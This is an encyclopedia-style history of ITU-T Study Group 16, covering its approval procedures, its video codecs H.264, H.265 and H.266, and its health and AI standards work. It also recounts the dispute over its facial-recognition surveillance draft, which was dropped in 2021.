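# ITU-T Study Group 16: its history, its mandate and its turn toward artificial intelligence

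## 1996–2016: how the group began and how its video standards were made

Study Group 16 (SG16) was the committee that wrote multimedia standards for the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), a United Nations agency. It belonged to ITU's standardization sector, ITU-T, whose members are states, companies and research bodies. SG16 first worked on videoconferencing, modems and the compression of speech, images and video, and later added television over the internet, digital health and, from 2017, artificial intelligence. It became known for the video codecs H.264 and H.265, which it developed jointly with two other international standards bodies, ISO and IEC. In 2025 ITU merged SG16 with the cable television group to form Study Group 21.

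### How ITU-T makes a standard

ITU-T's standards are called Recommendations, and they are voluntary unless a law or contract makes them binding. Committees called study groups draft them under the direction of the World Telecommunication Standardization Assembly (WTSA), which normally meets every four years. The interval between two assemblies is called a study period. In Resolution 2, the assembly gives each group a title, a mandate and a list of subjects on which it is the "lead", meaning that it coordinates work shared by several groups.

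A study group divides its field into Questions. Despite the name, a Question is a standing area of study, with a team of experts and a rapporteur who runs it. "Q6/16" is Question 6 of Study Group 16, on visual coding. Related Questions sit together in a working party. A standard comes about like this:

1. A member sends in a written contribution that proposes a new standard or a change to an old one. If the experts take it up, they open a work item, which is ITU-T's term for a single draft document.
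2. The Question's experts work on the draft at meetings and by correspondence, often for years.
3. When the text looks mature, the study group or working party either "consents" or "determines" it, depending on the approval route.
4. The wider membership has its say, and the text becomes a Recommendation or goes back for more work.

SG16 received 1,210 contributions over four years and produced 108 new Recommendations and 152 amended or revised ones, according to ITU's report to the 2016 assembly (ITU, 2016).

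By default, Recommendations go through the alternative approval process (AAP), which a study group starts by "consenting" a draft. The traditional approval process (TAP), which it starts by "determining" a draft, is for Recommendations "that have policy or regulatory implications" (ITU, 2023, a working draft of the AAP rules). The next edition (ITU, 2024) left the process itself unchanged. The split makes sense because governments want a formal say on texts that affect their laws, and have much less reason to want one on the layout of a compressed video file.

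Under AAP, consent leads to a last call, normally of four weeks, in which states and companies can comment. If they send no comments beyond typographical corrections, the draft becomes a Recommendation. Otherwise, according to ITU's *About AAP*, the experts try to resolve the comments, and the new text goes to either an additional review, normally of three weeks, or a study group meeting. The meeting aims for unopposed agreement, but the text passes if no more than one member state present objects.

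Under TAP, the group determines the text at one meeting, ITU formally consults the member states, and the text goes to a later meeting for a decision. A member state can also move an AAP draft to TAP by declaring at a meeting that the draft has policy or regulatory implications. Recommendations have the same status under either procedure.

AAP began in October 2000. Until 1988, according to Lightwave's *ITU-T accelerates standards process*, ITU approved its Recommendations only at the end of each four-year period. By the late 1990s approval typically took nine months, and AAP could shorten the time from consent to approval to ten weeks.

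A study group can also draw on a focus group, a temporary body that is open to non-members and prepares material but does not approve standards. SG16 had a focus group on accessible audiovisual media from November 2009 to October 2013, and a regular Question then took up its results.

### The founding and the early work

ITU documents give both 1996 and 1997 as the group's starting year, and both are right. The assembly (then called a "conference") met in Geneva in 1996 and decided to create the group. ITU's *WTSC-96* (1996), the list of Questions the assembly allocated to SG16, went online on 28 November that year. The group's first study period ran from 1997 to 2000, and its experts first met in March 1997, also in Geneva.

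ITU says SG16 was formed from Study Group 14 and parts of Study Groups 1 and 15. Study Group 14 had worked on modems, Study Group 1 had defined services such as videotelephony, and Study Group 15 had worked on terminals and coding. SG16 also took over a Question on data conferencing from Study Group 8, according to ITU's *Report of the Geneva Meeting (17-26 March 1997)* (1997).

The same report shows how the older approval route worked. Experts proposed a revised T.124, on conference control, for determination that March, and the decision was due in 1998. At every session, the data conferencing rapporteur also asked members to disclose patents relevant to the proposals. Microsoft and PictureTel filed statements on a draft for sharing applications between computers.

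SG16 inherited much of its early programme. H.310, for videoconferencing over broadband digital lines, was approved in March 1996, a year before the group first met. It is one of a family of standards, each for one kind of network. H.320 is for ISDN, the digital telephone network; H.324 is for ordinary telephone lines and later 3G mobile; and H.323 is for internet-type networks. Companies first used H.323 in meeting rooms, and telephone carriers then adopted it to carry voice calls. ITU's *SG 16 at a glance*, from the 2005–2008 period, calls it the most widely used protocol for voice over the internet and gives an unsourced estimate of billions of minutes of calls a month.

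A gateway has to convert a call that crosses from one kind of network to another. The H.248 series lets a controller direct these gateways, and operators can add functions in modules as needed. SG16 also maintained ITU-T's speech codecs and shared the JPEG and JPEG 2000 image standards with ISO and IEC.

### How a block-based video codec works

A codec consists of an encoder, which compresses video, and a decoder, which turns the compressed data back into pictures. Codecs are needed because uncompressed high-definition video at 30 pictures a second, in the usual 8-bit format, takes about 750 megabits per second, and a streaming service sends perhaps a hundredth of that.

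The encoder cuts each picture into blocks, of 16 by 16 pixels in H.264 and up to 64 by 64 in H.265. It predicts each block from data that the decoder will already have. It can continue the edges and shades of neighbouring blocks in the same picture, or it can find a similar patch in a picture it has already coded and record the displacement, called the motion vector (for example, seven pixels left and two up). It then subtracts the prediction from the real block. The difference, called the residual, is mostly close to zero if the prediction was good.

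A *transform*, related to the discrete cosine transform, rewrites the residual as a weighted sum of patterns that range from flat to finely striped. The weights, one for each pattern, are called coefficients. Usually a few are large and the rest are tiny.

The encoder then applies *quantization*, dividing every coefficient by a step size and rounding the result. With a step of 10, the coefficients 83, −12 and 4 become 8, −1 and 0, which the decoder multiplies back to 80, −10 and 0. The rounding discards information, and the step size is the main setting that controls the trade-off between picture quality and bit rate. Finally, *entropy coding* gives short codes to common values and long codes to rare ones, so the many zeros take up very few bits and no further information is lost.

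The decoder reverses the process by reading the codes, rescaling the coefficients, inverting the transform and adding the prediction. The encoder must do the same reconstruction, because its next prediction has to start from the picture the decoder has, not the original. If the encoder's and decoder's pictures differ even slightly, the error carries into every later picture predicted from them.

That is one reason why H.264 and H.265 fix the format of the bitstream and the exact result of decoding it. The other is that a television has to play streams from encoders its maker has never seen. Neither standard contains rules for how an encoder should search for motion, choose between predictions or set the step size. Developers commonly make those choices by minimizing *D* + λ*R*, where *D* is the distortion of the picture, *R* the number of bits and λ the weight they give each bit.

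This freedom lets a film studio spend hours on a compact encoding while a video call takes milliseconds, and the same decoder handles both. Companies can compete on encoders and improve them for years without anyone replacing a television. But conformity doesn't guarantee quality, since a bad encoder can produce ugly pictures in a valid stream. A decoder's output is either correct or incorrect, and manufacturers can check it with the conformance tests and reference software that SG16 published for both codecs.

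### H.264 and H.265

SG16's partner in this work was MPEG, the moving-picture group of ISO and IEC. ITU-T and MPEG had already shared the MPEG-2 Video standard, which ITU numbers H.262. In 2001 they formed the Joint Video Team, whose codec was approved in 2003 as H.264. ISO and IEC call their matching text Advanced Video Coding. ITU reported that by 2016 most of the world's video used H.264, including video on Blu-ray discs, YouTube, phones and surveillance cameras.

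A second team, the Joint Collaborative Team on Video Coding, followed in 2010 to develop the successor, H.265, also called High Efficiency Video Coding. ITU-T approved it in 2013. The experts then added extensions for higher bit depths, layered streams, several camera views, and screen content such as text and graphics. A separate joint team for 3D video developed some of these extensions.

According to ITU, H.265 needs about half the bit rate of H.264 for the same quality, so a film that took 8 megabits per second would take about 4. Engineers measure such savings by encoding the same clips with both codecs at several bit rates, plotting quality against bit rate, and comparing the curves at equal quality.

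"Quality" can mean the scores of viewers who watch the clips under controlled conditions, or the result of a formula, typically the peak signal-to-noise ratio. For 8-bit video, this ratio is 10 log₁₀(255²/MSE), where MSE is the mean squared difference between original and decoded pixels. The two measures can differ considerably. For H.266, the next codec, ITU's *Study Group 16 at a glance (2017-2021)* gives an expected bit-rate reduction of about 50% as judged by viewers, and a test result of about 40% by formula on ultra-high-definition clips. ITU states the H.265 figure without the clips, encoder settings or quality measure behind it, so it is best treated as approximate.

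Both codecs won Primetime Emmy awards, H.264 in 2008 and H.265 in 2017. In October 2015, SG16 and MPEG launched the Joint Video Exploration Team (JVET) to see how far compression could go beyond H.265.

### A remit wider than video

The codecs made SG16 famous, but the assemblies also kept giving it other work. Its first mandate, for 1997–2000, covered little beyond multimedia services and systems, though its first list of Questions already included one on access for people with disabilities (ITU's *Question 1/16*). The 2000 assembly added a lead role on e-business and e-commerce (ITU's *Resolution 2*, 2001). The 2004 assembly widened this to a lead role on "e-everything", with e-health and e-business as examples (ITU's *Resolution 2*, 2004).

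Study Group 16 could also take up new subjects between assemblies, when the Telecommunication Standardization Advisory Group (TSAG) coordinates the study groups. In *Debriefing the SG16 meeting concluded last Friday*, Okubo (2007) told colleagues about a new Question on television over internet-type networks (IPTV). Its experts started work at once, although TSAG had not yet reviewed the Question.

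By 2012 the group's lead roles, as listed in ITU's *Resolution 2* (2013), included IPTV, accessibility, communications for intelligent transport and applications of the internet of things. *Resolution 2* does not list e-health as a lead role, but ITU's *SG 16 at a glance (Study Period 2013 - 2016)* and the group's report to the 2016 assembly do. In 2015 TSAG created Study Group 20 for the internet of things, and SG16 handed over its Question on the subject.

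SG16's progress varied across the subjects in its mandate. In e-health, it had 45 Recommendations on personal health devices by mid-2016, transposed from the existing guidelines of an industry alliance, Continua. On vehicles, it had completed one Recommendation in four years, on the functions of a gateway between car and network. Speech coding, one of its oldest subjects, had gone into maintenance because the group no longer had the experts to continue it.

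The 2016 assembly, in Hammamet, gave SG16 seven lead roles in ITU's *Resolution 2* (2016), among them human factors, digital signage (together with IPTV) and the multimedia side of e-services. It also cut the Questions from the 18 of 2012 to 12. Speech, audio, modems and fax now shared a single Question. Yamamoto (2017), in *Introduction to ITU-T SG16 activities*, lists all twelve with their working parties:

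| Working party | Question | Subject |
|---|---|---|
| None (whole group) | Q1/16 | Multimedia coordination |
| 1: applications and content delivery | Q11/16 | Data conferencing and multimedia systems, with their terminals and gateways |
| | Q13/16 | IPTV platforms and end systems |
| | Q14/16 | Digital signage |
| | Q21/16 | Multimedia framework, applications and services |
| 2: e-services | Q24/16 | Human factors |
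| | Q26/16 | Accessibility |
| | Q27/16 | Vehicle gateways |
| | Q28/16 | E-health |
| 3: media coding and immersive environments | Q6/16 | Visual coding |
| | Q7/16 | Speech and audio coding, modems, fax and network signal processing |
| | Q8/16 | Immersive live experience |

Only Question 6 still worked on video compression, and no Question had artificial intelligence in its title. The closest work to artificial intelligence was in Question 21, which ITU described as an incubator for new ideas. Its experts had written two Recommendations on speech-to-speech translation over a network, F.745 on the service's requirements and H.625 on its architecture. ITU already counted machine translation as artificial intelligence work.

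## 2017–2021: the first AI Question, health benchmarks and a dispute over facial recognition

Between January 2017 and January 2022, SG16 set up its first Question on artificial intelligence and three others on visual surveillance, distributed ledgers and digital culture. A distributed ledger is a database that several parties keep jointly; blockchains are the best-known kind. The period ran for five years instead of four because ITU postponed the 2020 assembly to March 2022 during the COVID-19 pandemic. Noah Luo of Huawei, the Chinese equipment maker, chaired the group throughout.

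### Four new Questions

ITU lists the new Questions and their rapporteurs as follows:

| Question | Subject | Rapporteur |
|---|---|---|
| Q5/16 | AI-enabled multimedia applications | Yuntao Wang, CAICT |
| Q12/16 | Visual surveillance | Yuan Zhang, China Telecom |
| Q22/16 | Distributed ledgers and e-services | Kai Wei, CAICT |
| Q23/16 | Digital culture | Hong (Norman) Chen, Beijing University of Posts and Telecommunications |

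The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT) is a government research institute. Q5, Q12 and Q22 were active by July 2019, and Q23 first met in June 2020.

Most of the material came from Q21, the incubator. Its experts had worked on surveillance, ledgers and digital culture, and had shared the AI work with Q24, which covered human factors. That early AI work largely concerned speech and language, and included a framework for language-learning systems and interfaces for question-answering services. Q24 kept some AI work after Q5 was created. In 2020, for example, its experts completed H.862.3, on voice interfaces for care services such as nursing robots.

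All four rapporteurs worked for Chinese organizations, but the leadership of the older Questions was more mixed. Gary Sullivan of Microsoft led visual coding, Miran Choi of the Korean institute ETRI led human factors, and Masahito Kawamori of Keio University in Japan led both accessibility and e-health.

Q5 grew quickly. At the June and July 2020 meeting, its experts held ten sessions and opened ten of the study group's 26 new work items (ITU, 2020).

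### The first AI Recommendations

At the same meeting, Q5 completed its first Recommendation, F.748.11. It sets out metrics and methods for benchmarking the processors that run deep neural networks, the layered models behind most modern AI.

These processors are used for training, in which a network's internal weights change as it works through examples, and for inference, in which the finished network processes new data. Chip makers tend to quote a chip's maximum number of operations per second, but in practice chips often fall well short of it because they have to wait for data from memory. A benchmark avoids this problem by running the same network on the same data on every chip. Testers can then measure how many images each chip handles per second, how long a single image takes, and how much energy the chip uses.

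Testers also need to check accuracy. A chip can run faster if it stores the weights with fewer bits, but the network may then make more mistakes. Suppose one chip classifies 2,000 images a second with 76% of them correct, and another classifies 3,000 with 71% correct. The second chip is faster, but testers can't call it better until they have set a minimum accuracy.

F.748.11 matters only if buyers and test laboratories choose to use it, because a chip works without it. A television, by contrast, must follow H.265 to play H.265 streams. Buyers and laboratories also had an alternative to F.748.11 in MLPerf, an industry benchmark launched in 2018.

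Two more AI Recommendations followed in April 2021, as ITU (2021) reported to TSAG. F.748.12 describes a method for evaluating deep learning software, and F.748.13 describes a framework for shared machine learning, in which several organizations train a model together without revealing their data to each other. By the end of the period, SG16 had also added texts on "digital humans" (computer-generated human figures) and on machine vision in factories.

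ITU credits SG16 with 234 new and revised Recommendations over the period. ITU's summary of AI work lists 14 of these, or 6% of the total. The real share is somewhat higher, because ITU put some AI texts under other headings, including one on flight control for civilian drones. Conformance tests for personal health devices, such as thermometers and blood pressure monitors, accounted for 79 Recommendations (nine new and 70 revised), or a third of the total.

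It is hard to tell whether the group was busier than in the previous period. ITU counts 919 contributions and calls this a rise from 803, but its report to the 2016 assembly gave the earlier total as 1,210. Unless ITU changed how it counted, 803 and 1,210 can't both be right.

### AI for health and for driving

SG16 also used focus groups to reach people who had never worked on telecommunication standards. It wrote in its report to the 2022 assembly that it had created none in this period, but a later part of the report gives the founding dates of three. The earlier statement is a mistake, probably left over from a previous report.

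SG16 founded the first focus group, on AI for health, with the World Health Organization (WHO) in July 2018. Its chair was Thomas Wiegand of Germany's Fraunhofer HHI, who was also associate rapporteur for visual coding. The group aimed to create a standard way to assess AI models that help with diagnosis, triage or treatment decisions.

The members split into topic groups, each for one medical problem, such as dental imaging, skin lesions, snakebites or falls among older people. Each group had to agree on what data a model would receive, what answer it should give and how to score the answer. The plan was then to collect test cases with known answers, keep them secret, and run developers' models on them.

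Secrecy matters because a developer who has the test cases can train a model on them. The model may then score very well by reproducing answers from its training data, and do much worse on new patients. Hidden test data prevent this, but a high score can still mislead. If all the test images come from one hospital with one type of scanner, the score is weak evidence of how the model will perform on patients elsewhere. An average can also hide failures. For example, a model that is right for 95% of 900 light-skinned patients and 60% of 100 dark-skinned patients is still right for 91.5% overall.

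By February 2022 the group had more than 50 documents in preparation. The main outputs ITU lists from that time are largely about how to take part: a call for proposals, a policy on handling data and a guide for new members. Others are more directly useful to outsiders, including a checklist for authors and reviewers of dental AI research and guidance on digital technologies in the COVID-19 emergency, but the list contains no benchmark results.

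SG16 extended the focus group's two-year term twice, to July 2023. That month ITU, WHO and the World Intellectual Property Organization launched the Global Initiative on AI for Health to continue the work. In October 2023 WHO published guidance on regulating AI for health that came from one of the focus group's working groups. The focus group therefore influenced health policy, but its original idea, a common test for any developer's model, had not become a routine service when the group closed.

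The focus group on AI for driving began in October 2019 under Bryn Balcombe, from the British government's digital department. It studied how to show that an automated vehicle drives at least as well as a competent and careful human. Part of the discussion was about the "Molly problem", an imagined case in which a driverless car hits a girl called Molly and nobody sees it happen. Members discussed what the car should be able to report about what it detected and did. The group closed in 2022, after preparing reports on a protocol for recording such safety data.

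The third focus group, on multimedia in vehicles, produced results for SG16 sooner. Before the period ended, two of its documents became Recommendations F.749.3, on requirements, and H.551, on architecture.

### Safe listening

SG16 also worked with WHO on H.870, a 2018 standard unrelated to AI. It contains guidelines for phones and music players to help people avoid damaging their hearing. The device estimates how much sound the user has received, shows the total, and gives warnings and advice.

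The calculation depends on the *sound dose*, which combines loudness with time. For adults, the weekly allowance in H.870 is equivalent to 40 hours at 80 decibels. (These are A-weighted decibels, which take account of the ear's differing sensitivity to low and high notes.) Each increase of 3 decibels doubles the sound energy and so halves the permitted time. At a level of *L* decibels, the weekly time in hours is:

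*T* = 40 × 2^((80 − *L*)/3)

The weekly allowance is therefore 20 hours at 83 decibels, 10 at 86, 5 at 89, or an hour and a quarter at 95. Someone who listens for 10 hours at 83 decibels uses half the allowance. Two more hours at 89 decibels use another 40%, which leaves 10%, or half an hour at 89.

H.870 expresses the same allowance, 40 hours at 80 decibels, as 1.6 pascal-squared hours. A level of 80 decibels is a sound pressure of 0.2 pascals, and 0.2² × 40 = 1.6. A stricter setting, intended for children, allows 40 hours at 75 decibels, which reduces the time allowed at 83 decibels from 20 hours to a little over six.

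A phone can only estimate the dose from the music signal and the volume setting, because the level at the ear also depends on the headphones, and one pair can be many decibels louder than another. Testing is therefore important, and SG16 approved a test specification for H.870 in April 2021, then began looking for laboratories to carry out the tests. It finished a second edition of the standard in January 2022 and was considering how to apply the same principles to video games and e-sports.

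### H.266

SG16 consented to its next video codec, H.266 (Versatile Video Coding), in July 2020. JVET, its joint team with ISO and IEC, had developed the codec.

H.266 keeps the block-based design of H.264 and H.265 but gives the encoder more choices. Blocks can be as large as 128 by 128 pixels, and the encoder can divide them into more shapes. H.266 can also describe motion that includes rotation and zoom, whereas H.265 can describe only straight shifts. Machine learning played a small part in the design. One tool for predicting a block from its neighbours uses fixed tables of weights, which the designers obtained by training on example pictures.

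On ITU's figures, a 4K film that needs 32 megabits per second in H.264 would need about 16 in H.265. In H.266 it would need about 8 if viewers judge the quality, or 9.6 if it is calculated with a formula. A two-hour film would therefore take up 28.8 gigabytes in H.264, 14.4 in H.265 and between 7.2 and 8.6 in H.266.

In April 2021 JVET also took over maintaining H.262, H.264 and H.265, which gave SG16's video specialists one joint team for all four codecs. Image experts were starting to discuss AI-based compression with the JPEG committee.

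### The draft on face recognition

The period's main dispute was over a draft called F.FRAVSReqs. ITU registered it in November 2017, according to ITU's *Requirements for face recognition application in visual surveillance systems* (2017). Yuan Zhang of China Telecom, one of the draft's two editors, later became rapporteur of Q12, the Question responsible for it.

Chinese organizations supplied much of the text. ITU's *F.FRAVSReqs* (2018) lists China Telecom, the equipment maker ZTE and two Chinese research bodies as the sponsors of four clauses. ITU's *F.FRAVSReqs* (2019) records that China Telecom proposed three more in September 2019. The titles and sponsors are public on ITU's website, but only members can open the documents.

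Leaked documents revealed the draft on 1 December 2019. The Financial Times' *Chinese tech groups shaping UN facial recognition standards* named ZTE, China Telecom and the camera maker Dahua among the companies proposing ITU standards for face recognition and other surveillance.

Axios' *China's move on face-recognition standards* (2019) explained that such standards would serve an ordinary technical purpose by letting different companies' surveillance equipment work together. A city could then buy cameras from one supplier and face-matching software from another. Axios also pointed to a commercial motive, because a standard modelled on existing Chinese products gives their makers a head start.

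But the draft went beyond connecting equipment. It required systems to store facial features including race, skin colour, birthmarks and scars, according to *Comments to the UN High Commissioner for Human Rights* (2023) by ITIF, a US think tank. Its suggested uses included checking employees' attendance, helping police check people in public places, and finding wanted criminals by comparing "the country's fugitive library with the local population library". Human rights lawyers objected that this was policy rather than technical specification. ITIF added that such a database could support ethnic profiling, and pointed to China's use of face recognition against the Uighurs, a mostly Muslim minority.

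According to Biometric Update's *Standards for biometric surveillance being drafted for ITU by Chinese businesses*, Mehwish Ansari of the rights group Article 19 also complained that hardly any specialists in human rights or data protection attended ITU's standards meetings. ITU's study groups department acknowledged that civil society and consumer groups rarely attended, according to ITIF.

ITIF argued that an approved standard would have had little force because ITU standards are voluntary. If governments refused to use it, companies would have little reason to build to it. ITIF thought people worried about surveillance should focus on national laws instead. Richard Wingfield of Global Partners Digital, which works on human rights online, told the Financial Times that African states tend to accept what China and ITU put forward because they lack the resources to write standards themselves.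 Both points can be true, since the United States or the EU can easily ignore an ITU text, while a government that is buying a whole surveillance system and has few engineers of its own may well copy the text into its rules.

In *Corporations and the Making of Public Standards in International Law*, the legal scholar Jan Wouters writes that companies have always had a large role in technical standards, and that Western countries long used standards bodies to spread their own norms. He attributes Western governments' alarm to the scale and coordination of the Chinese effort. China sends the largest delegations to ITU's study groups, and Huawei alone has reportedly made some 2,000 proposals there. In the same years, Western governments were also opposing, in other study groups, a Chinese plan for a new internet protocol.

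The governments first challenged the draft on procedure. SG16 had been handling it under AAP, the faster approval process. In spring 2020 the European Commission argued that it belonged under TAP, which requires an unopposed final decision. The Commission's main objection to the content was that the draft had no safeguards for personal data or privacy, so nobody could lawfully apply it under the EU's data protection regulation. The United States, Canada and Australia shared the concerns and questioned whether ITU had any mandate to set such norms. Romania argued that ethical limits had to come before any standard.

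According to ITU's record, the work item switched to TAP in March 2020, and the switch was confirmed in June. ITU's *F.FRAVSReqs* (2020) shows that 14 European states and the EU formally asked for the switch that June. At the SG16 meeting that followed, the experts discussed several ways forward but agreed on none.

China Telecom tried again in December 2020. According to Wouters, twenty EU member states, the Commission, the United Kingdom, the United States, Canada, Australia and Japan opposed the text. The chair worked for China Telecom, and so had to judge whether there was consensus on a text that the chair's own employer wanted approved. Wouters writes that the chair seemed to have trouble accepting that there was none.

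In April 2021, 19 European states and the EU proposed dropping the draft, as listed in ITU's *F.FRAVSReqs* (2021), and SG16 agreed to stop work on it. The group continued its other surveillance work. At the same meeting, according to ITU, it consented three standards, on software-defined cameras, edge computing and network testing, and opened four new work items.

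## 2022–2024: the new mandate from WTSA-20 and the work done under it

When SG16 dropped the face recognition draft in April 2021, its experts were already working to a new list of Questions, although WTSA-20, the assembly that was supposed to approve the list, had not yet met. WTSA-20 was planned for 2020 but took place in March 2022, so SG16 got its new mandate more than a year after its new Questions.

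### The Questions of January 2021

According to ITU, the members discussed a new title and mandate as early as October 2019 and finished the text of 14 Questions in July 2020. They also considered a new Question on multimedia in vehicles but decided to widen Q27 instead.

After ITU postponed the assembly, TSAG followed a continuity plan and put the new Questions into force itself. SG16's new Questions took effect on 18 January 2021, according to ITU's *Report of the seventh TSAG meeting* (2021). TSAG can also change mandates between assemblies, but it did not change SG16's, so the group worked on the new Questions under its 2016 mandate for over a year.

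| Question | Subject from January 2021 | What changed |
|---|---|---|
| Q1/16 | Multimedia and digital services coordination | Added "digital services" |
| Q5/16 | AI-enabled multimedia applications | Same title |
| Q6/16 | Visual, audio and signal coding | Took over Q7 (speech, audio, modems and fax) |
| Q8/16 | Immersive live experience | Same title |
| Q11/16 | Multimedia systems, terminals, gateways and data conferencing | Same title |
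| Q12/16 | Intelligent visual systems | Formerly "visual surveillance" |
| Q13/16 | Content delivery and IP-based television | Took over Q14 (digital signage) and content delivery from Q21 |
| Q21/16 | Multimedia framework, applications and services | Lost content delivery |
| Q22/16 | Multimedia aspects of distributed ledgers and e-services | Added "multimedia aspects" |
| Q23/16 | Digital culture | Same title |
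| Q24/16 | Human factors for intelligent user interfaces | Formerly human factors for "quality of life" |
| Q26/16 | Accessibility | Same title |
| Q27/16 | Vehicular multimedia | Formerly "vehicle gateway platform" |
| Q28/16 | Digital health | Formerly "e-health" |

Q7 had little left to do. In five years its experts had updated two existing speech codecs and developed no new ones. ITU attributes both mergers to its pandemic plans, but members were already discussing the merger of Q7 into Q6 in October 2019, before the pandemic. Work on video coding was much more active. Q6's tasks already included a successor to H.266, although SG16 had approved H.266 itself less than five months earlier.

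Q12 got a broader name, but its main subject was still surveillance. ITU describes video surveillance as the typical application of an intelligent visual system, and cites in support of the Question a forecast that the surveillance market would grow from $36.9 billion in 2018 to $68.3 billion in 2023. Under Q5, face recognition remained one of the AI services that the experts could develop ways to evaluate.

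ITU's argument for Q5 is mainly about data. A model that recognizes objects in pictures usually learns from pictures that people have labelled. Without a common label format, one company can't use the pictures that another has labelled, and both have to pay for the same work. ITU-T has always dealt with interoperability problems like this one, but it was less familiar with Q5's other main task, measuring how well AI applications perform.

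### The mandate of March 2022

WTSA-20 adopted SG16's proposed mandate almost word for word. The group's title changed from "Multimedia coding, systems and applications" to "Multimedia and related digital technologies". Coding disappeared from the title and from the first lead role, though it remained among the group's responsibilities. The number of lead roles stayed at seven:

| Lead roles in 2016 | Lead roles in 2022 |
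|---|---|
| Multimedia coding, systems and applications | Multimedia technologies, applications, systems and services |
| IPTV and digital signage | IP-based television services and digital signage |
| Accessibility for persons with disabilities | Human factors and accessibility for digital inclusion |
| Human factors | Merged with accessibility |
| Multimedia aspects of intelligent transport communications | Multimedia aspects of automotive-related intelligent services |
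| Multimedia aspects of e-services | Multimedia aspects of digital health |
| Ubiquitous multimedia applications | Dropped |
| None | Digital culture |
| None | Multimedia aspects of distributed ledgers |

Artificial intelligence is not on the list. The assembly gave the lead role on machine learning to Study Group 13, which works on future networks. In SG16's part of ITU's Resolution 2, AI is named only in the last of 16 items of work, "AI-enabled multimedia applications".

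Eight of the 11 study groups had AI in their mandate or guidance. Study Group 17, for example, covered the security of AI, and Study Group 5 covered its environmental effects. SG16 covered multimedia, which gave it broad scope for AI work because many AI systems work on images, sound or video.

The guidance also commits SG16 to consider "societal and ethical aspects of intelligent applications". This wording was in the group's own proposal, which seems to date largely from October 2019, so it probably wasn't a response to the face recognition dispute. The draft in that dispute didn't leak until December. The guidance sets no procedure for considering these aspects, such as a privacy review before approval, so the commitment's effect depends on members raising the subject.

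Governments disagreed about how far ITU-T should go with AI. According to Global Partners Digital's *Navigating Human Rights in the Digital Environment* (2024), the assembly considered a resolution that could have expanded ITU-T's mandate to include developing AI standards. It didn't adopt the resolution, but put the operative clauses in its meeting report. Later in 2022, the Plenipotentiary Conference, ITU's highest body, adopted a resolution on AI, but it concerned capacity building, not standards.

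Global Partners Digital worried that ITU-T would move from studying and applying new technologies to standardizing them, which it considered beyond ITU-T's remit. SG16 had already been approving AI standards since 2020 and needed no special resolution to continue.

### From whole systems to building blocks

In its report to WTSA-20, SG16 divided its work into three kinds. The first was traditional multimedia, such as videoconferencing, compression and television. The second was services for particular industries, including health, finance, culture and transport. The third was "enabling technologies", parts that engineers can use in many different systems.

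According to ITU, the group had also moved away from defining complete systems, as it had done in older families of standards such as H.323, for calls over internet-type networks. More recently it had concentrated on reusable building blocks and on higher-level texts that set out requirements or an architecture without prescribing the technology.

This description is fair, but it covers two very different kinds of document. A video codec is a building block, and its specification is one of the most exact documents a standards body can produce. An architecture document may only name the main parts of a system and what each should do, so two companies can both follow it and still build products that don't work together. Most of SG16's AI texts were of this second kind.

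### The growth in AI standards

Activity increased soon after the assembly. ITU counted 117 contributions at the January 2022 meeting and 155 (ITU, 2022) at the October meeting.

The numbering of Study Group 16's standards suggests that its AI work then grew quickly. Most of the recent AI standards have numbers that start with F.748. The highest was F.748.16 in January 2022 and F.748.39 in April 2024, so the group used 23 new numbers in a little over two years, compared with six in the previous five years. This count is rough, because a few of the new numbers belong to other subjects and some AI texts have numbers in other series. Standards on distributed ledgers grew in much the same way, from F.751.4 to F.751.22.

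SG16 held its last full meeting of the period in Rennes, France, in April 2024. According to ITU (2024), the group approved two AI Recommendations there, started the approval of six more and opened 12 new AI work items. The six included the architecture of an AI cloud platform, a structure for databases of multimedia knowledge, and a platform for operating and maintaining electricity grids, which is well outside the usual meaning of multimedia.

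All eight titles contain "requirements", "framework" or "architecture". None mentions generative AI or foundation models (large models trained on broad data and adapted to many tasks), although ChatGPT had been available for more than 16 months. Drafts often take years, which makes the omission less surprising. In Rennes, the group did start work on a related subject, a framework for verifying that multimedia content is authentic, which ITU thought could help against fake news and media.

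The meeting's work on video only maintained existing standards. The experts sent new editions of H.264 and H.265 for approval, along with revised reference software for H.266. They also called for proposals for a new standard for compressing biomedical signals.

AI had begun to enter compression through JPEG AI, which SG16 agreed in January 2022 to pursue jointly with the JPEG committee. JPEG AI uses a neural network that learns from example pictures how to compress an image, rather than a transform designed by engineers. Q6 led the work with help from Q5. A standard of this kind has to be as exact as a video codec, unlike most of Q5's output.

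### F.748.24: who contributed what?

F.748.24, one of the two AI Recommendations that SG16 approved in Rennes, is a framework for evaluating contributions to *federated learning*, in which organizations train a model together. Each organization trains a copy of the model on its own data and sends only the changes to the weights to a coordinator. The coordinator averages the changes and sends out the improved model for the next round.

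The participants may then want to share the income from the model, or to find out whether anyone is benefiting without contributing. The arrangement is meant to keep their data private, so they can't inspect each other's data and have to judge each contribution by its effect on the model.

Suppose three clinics train a model to answer a yes-or-no question about a scan. Guessing is right 50% of the time. Clinics A and B have nearly identical data, while C has something different:

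| Clinics taking part | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 50% |
| A or B alone, or A and B | 70% |
| C alone | 60% |
| A and C, or B and C | 80% |
| All three | 80% |

The simplest method is to remove one clinic's data and see how much worse the model gets. Accuracy falls by 10 points without C, but it doesn't fall if only A or only B is removed, because either one's data can replace the other's. This method gives all the credit to C, although A and B together account for most of the improvement.

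Another method, the Shapley value, comes from game theory. It imagines the clinics joining one at a time, records how much each adds on arrival, and averages the result over every possible order. With *v*(*S*) for the accuracy that a set of clinics *S* achieves, clinic *i* gets the average of

*v*(*S* with *i*) − *v*(*S*)

where *S* is the set of clinics that joined before it. Clinic A adds 20 points if it arrives before B and nothing if it arrives after, so it averages 10. B also gets 10, and C always adds 10. The three shares add up to 30 points, the whole improvement from 50% to 80%.

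The Shapley value seems fairer here, but it takes a lot of computation. Three clinics form eight possible sets, counting the empty one, while 20 form more than a million, so in practice engineers have to estimate it. Both methods also need test data that everyone trusts, since a participant who controls the test can bias the result.

In this example, two reasonable methods divide the credit completely differently, so an agreed procedure is useful. Such a procedure is harder to standardize than a codec, because a tester can check whether a decoded picture is right, while the participants here have to choose what they mean by a fair share.

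### Objections from governments

F.748.24 went through TAP, a slower procedure in which ITU consults the member states, and which SG16 had rarely used. ITU describes F.747.10, a January 2022 text on distributed ledgers, as the first TAP Recommendation in the group's history. That can only be true of the years since AAP began in 2000, because SG16 was already using TAP in 1997.

By 2024 TAP was a regular part of the group's work. In Rennes five texts passed under it, two of them only after discussion of concerns from member states. One was an AI text on collecting data from many people's devices, and the other was about user interfaces for emergency workers.

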